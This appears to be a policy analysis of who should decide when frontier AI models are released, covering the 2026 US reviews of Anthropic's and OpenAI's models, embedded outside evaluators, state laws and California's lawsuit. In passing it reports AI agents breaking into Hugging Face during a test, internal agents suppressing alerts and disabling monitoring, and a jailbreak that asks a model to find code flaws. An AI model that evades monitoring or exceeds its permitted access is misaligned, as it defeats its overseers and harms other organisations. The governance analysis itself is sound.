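American developers haven't agreed on a limit either. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that OpenAI's plan would need Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit to accept the same measurements and restrictions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, but Google has since released models faster. Microsoft has published a score but hasn't agreed to stop at any particular score. Anthropic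 may have a legal reason for its silence, because until 14 December it is in a quiet period, during which securities rules restrict what a newly listed company can safely publish.

A partial agreement could still reduce some risks. Suppose three developers race, and each independently has a 3% chance per year of losing control of a model with disastrous results. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9% a year (1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09). If two developers slowed down enough to remove their share of the risk, the total would fall to 3%, even if the third kept advancing at full speed. The benefit would be smaller if the third developer took on the others' customers and staff and became more reckless, or if the main danger came from whichever developer first reached a certain level of ability.

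## Who should decide when a model is released

No common limit is in force, so each developer still decides for itself when its models are ready. In June and July 2026 the US government briefly took over part of that decision from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in November OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. Both episodes give some evidence on whether anyone else would decide better than the developers.

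Whoever decides when to release a model has to know what it can do and how well its safeguards work. They also need a reason to make the right decision, someone to hold them accountable, and the ability to decide quickly enough for the decision to matter.

| | Developer | Independent assessors | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sees the whole model, its training and its incident records | See what the developer agrees to show them | Has classified intelligence about attackers, but needs the developer's help to study the model |
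| Incentives | Earns money from a release and loses ground by waiting | Depend on a reputation for accuracy, but also on the developer's permission to come back | Wants security, but also has political and industrial aims |
| Accountability | Answers to its board, its investors and the courts | Answer mainly to the people who read their reports | Answers to voters, legislators and courts, if it acts under a public process |
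| Speed | Can decide in days | Need weeks or months | Cleared one model in 13 days; the June order allows up to 30 |

The developer knows the most about its model, and at OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision on release unless the board intervenes. But the company earns the revenue from a release, while other people bear most of the harm if the decision is wrong. This conflict of interest is the main reason to involve an outsider, and it is a good reason only if the outsider can learn enough to judge whether the model should be released.

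### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

President Trump had planned to sign a broad order on AI security on 21 May, but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June sets up a voluntary framework and does not require licensing or preclearance.

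Under the order, the government uses classified benchmarking to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model. This period comes before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick. The public usually gets a model after those partners do, so its wait could be much longer.

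A full 30-day review is long for this market. It would equal 40% of the 75 days that GPT-6 Astra spent as OpenAI's leading model. Another law firm's summary, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their launch schedules should allow for the review. It added that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

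Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies 60 days for their part of the work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). That deadline was 1 August, so when the government intervened against two developers in June, it had not yet finished the process meant for such cases.

### The directive that took Fable 5 offline

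Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either one. The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its national-security export controls. These normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries, but US rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, which probably explains the directive's reach. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export-control powers for such a purpose.

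Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship, and a mistake could have broken the law. The rule about foreigners therefore had the effect of a recall, although the June order had created no recall power.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learnt of a jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

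If Anthropic was right, the recall barely improved security, because anyone who wanted such help could get it elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider.

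The government's general case was stronger than its evidence about this jailbreak. Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software. Sacks complained that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", but conceded there was "some truth to it". After a warning like that, a government can hardly leave the decision to release the model entirely to its developer. It can also reasonably act before it has proof, because it can put a model back online within weeks, but nobody can reverse an attack on a power grid.

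That argument justifies a short emergency suspension, but not withholding the reasons from the company, which needs them to fix the fault. Nationality is also a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one can.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. SecureBio and OpenAI later found that Astra's refusals also failed against some prompts, which supports that prediction.

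### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and opened it to about 20 customers. The company had shown government officials its plans and the model's abilities before the launch, and it limited the preview at their request. The government approved each customer's access individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

A few hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline for longer, even though it was the version with more safeguards. That order would make sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted filters. Fable 5 was back by 9 July, when only a narrow set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.

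OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated it, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). Officials were particularly interested in the model's coding, biology and cybersecurity abilities. Altman said the commerce secretary, treasury secretary and national cyber director took part, and he described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. It is unclear what standard Sol had to meet.

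The restriction also had a weaker legal footing than the action against Anthropic. The June order provided for voluntary review, not a list of approved customers, and OpenAI described what it received as a request. But officials had taken a rival's best product off the market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was choosing who got access company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight."

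OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". Its announcement argued that the process keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the best way to get to a broad release within weeks. Fortune reported that the company was also working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI therefore objected mainly to having to ask permission for each customer, and left room for some form of government review.

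OpenAI lost only 13 days of public sales to the delay, fewer than it later gave up voluntarily with Astra. The uncertainty was probably worse for the company, because it could not know how long the review would take or what would satisfy the reviewers.

Altman also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. A government that owned shares in a developer would profit from that developer's releases, and perhaps from delays to its rivals. Even if officials ignored this financial interest, competitors would have reason to doubt their decisions.

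The review also covered only the product being released. The same week the government cleared Sol for the public, agents running Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, a break-in that no review of releases would have prevented.

### From outside tests to embedded evaluators

Independent assessors don't compete with the developer or answer to voters, but they can examine only what the developer gives them access to. To test Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a version without guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its account before publication.

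Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company behaves, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo wants developers to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-level access.

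Anthropic committed to this in September, and on 12 September Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it does little more than publicize the companies' promises.

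According to ITPro, OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November and linked them to the accord. The details of Apollo's access come mainly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The details of the Transluce agreement come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it can use | Main limits |
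|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Relevant code and data, training results with the model's reasoning, and partly trained versions of models; six people for four months | Only agreed models, claims and periods; OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to |
| METR | Partly trained versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreement |
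| Transluce | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, and safety case documents; six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the team and any further access; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, for analysing models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; the announcement leaves "deep" undefined |

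Under the published terms, none of the four has the power to block or delay a release. Transluce's agreement comes closest. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and can take disputes over access to the same committee. The board can reverse a release decision, so the directors could stop a model if a finding were bad enough.

Assessors can also influence developers by publishing their findings. In November, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, and the report led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But publicity works slowly, and a company can release a model before an assessor's report is ready.

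OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential material, but they can explain how doing so affected their conclusions. Transluce will also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. Both rights are valuable because they let readers see where evidence is missing. The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is a much more damaging restriction, because outsiders know least about those models.

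### Why critics say OpenAI broke its pledge

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems as they arise. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

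Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately in a collaboration with outsiders, according to thezvi, who thinks the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The published terms support his point about access, though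 as a former employee he may hold a grudge.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI's control over the assessment's staff and scope. It also noted that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had so much material to read that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI. Even so, its example shows that giving outside researchers access does little good if they don't have time to use it.

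OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The company has reason to protect its secrets, and a short pilot is a sensible way to learn how to protect them while giving outsiders access.

Altman promised employee-like access without describing it as a distant goal, but the November agreements don't provide it. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The follow-up that Transluce plans for early 2027 should come closer to such a check, because it will include information on how test results affect release decisions.

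Early experience has not been encouraging. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. EconoTimes is a small outlet, but the complaint is consistent with the limits Apollo described at the start.

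### Duties to disclose and powers to stop

Most of the new laws on frontier AI require developers to publish or report information. Finishing the paperwork can delay a launch slightly, but these requirements don't let officials refuse permission.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The act doesn't allow the state to block a release just because officials consider the model dangerous.

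The duty to follow the framework turns a company's own promises into legal obligations, but a vague promise is hard to enforce. A court could easily tell whether a company had run a test it promised to run, but would struggle to decide whether the company had "sufficiently minimized" a risk. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their rules vague, and the law may penalise those that write precise ones.

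New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that prohibition, leaving disclosure duties but no legal standard for release. Illinois adds a requirement for outside audits. An audit could test whether a developer followed its own rules, a question that OpenAI's November agreements leave out, but an unfavourable audit is not an order to stop.

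Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, developers don't need the Commission's approval before launch. Under the act's code of practice, they send the EU's AI Office a safety report on a new model around the time of release. OpenAI (2026) presents its Frontier Governance Framework as a way to meet both this code and the California act. The Commission is likely to act after a model is on sale, but it would have to follow a legal procedure of the kind Anthropic asked for in June.

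### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, the day the company announced its assessors. He alleged that OpenAI had failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He described the attack as one of 80 known incidents and blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety".

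Bonta also claims that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. He points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

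An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. The company pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and continuing cooperation with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems, which supports a complaint about unequal treatment but doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI ignored signs of trouble before the attack.

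The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which OpenAI earned in less than three minutes, on average, in the third quarter. The court could reach a much larger total by counting violations differently. But an order on how OpenAI must test its models would probably matter more than any fine, and it would cover internal use, which a review of releases does not.

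Lawsuits are a slow way to make rules about when models are released. A judge considers harm that has already happened and may take years to rule, by which time the developer has replaced the model. The threat of a suit can still change what a developer does before release, if it expects to lose more in court than it gains by releasing sooner.

### Giving several bodies a say

A release could require the developer, an assessor and the state to agree. Suppose each would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If all three must agree, the chance of clearing a dangerous model falls from 20% to 0.8% (0.2³ = 0.008), but the chance of blocking a safe one rises from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27).

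The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the assessor and the state rely on the developer's tests and records, a fault the developer missed may mislead all three. An extra vote therefore adds much less than an extra source of evidence, which is why the dispute over access at OpenAI matters more than the number of assessors the company invited.

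The state would also need enough staff to keep up with releases. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in 36 days last autumn. If each had gone through a 30-day review, officials would have had more than three Google models under review on average (4 × 30 / 36 ≈ 3.3), plus any from other companies. A reviewing agency would so have to concentrate on models much more capable than those already on sale.

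Any deadline also needs a rule for what happens if it passes without a decision. If the developer may then release the model, an overworked agency will approve models by default. If the developer has to keep waiting, officials can block a model indefinitely without giving a reason, much as OpenAI and Trahan feared in June. It would be reasonable to let ordinary models go ahead and hold those rated Critical, because wrongly releasing a Critical model does far more damage. But the developer currently assigns that rating itself, so an outsider would have to check it first.
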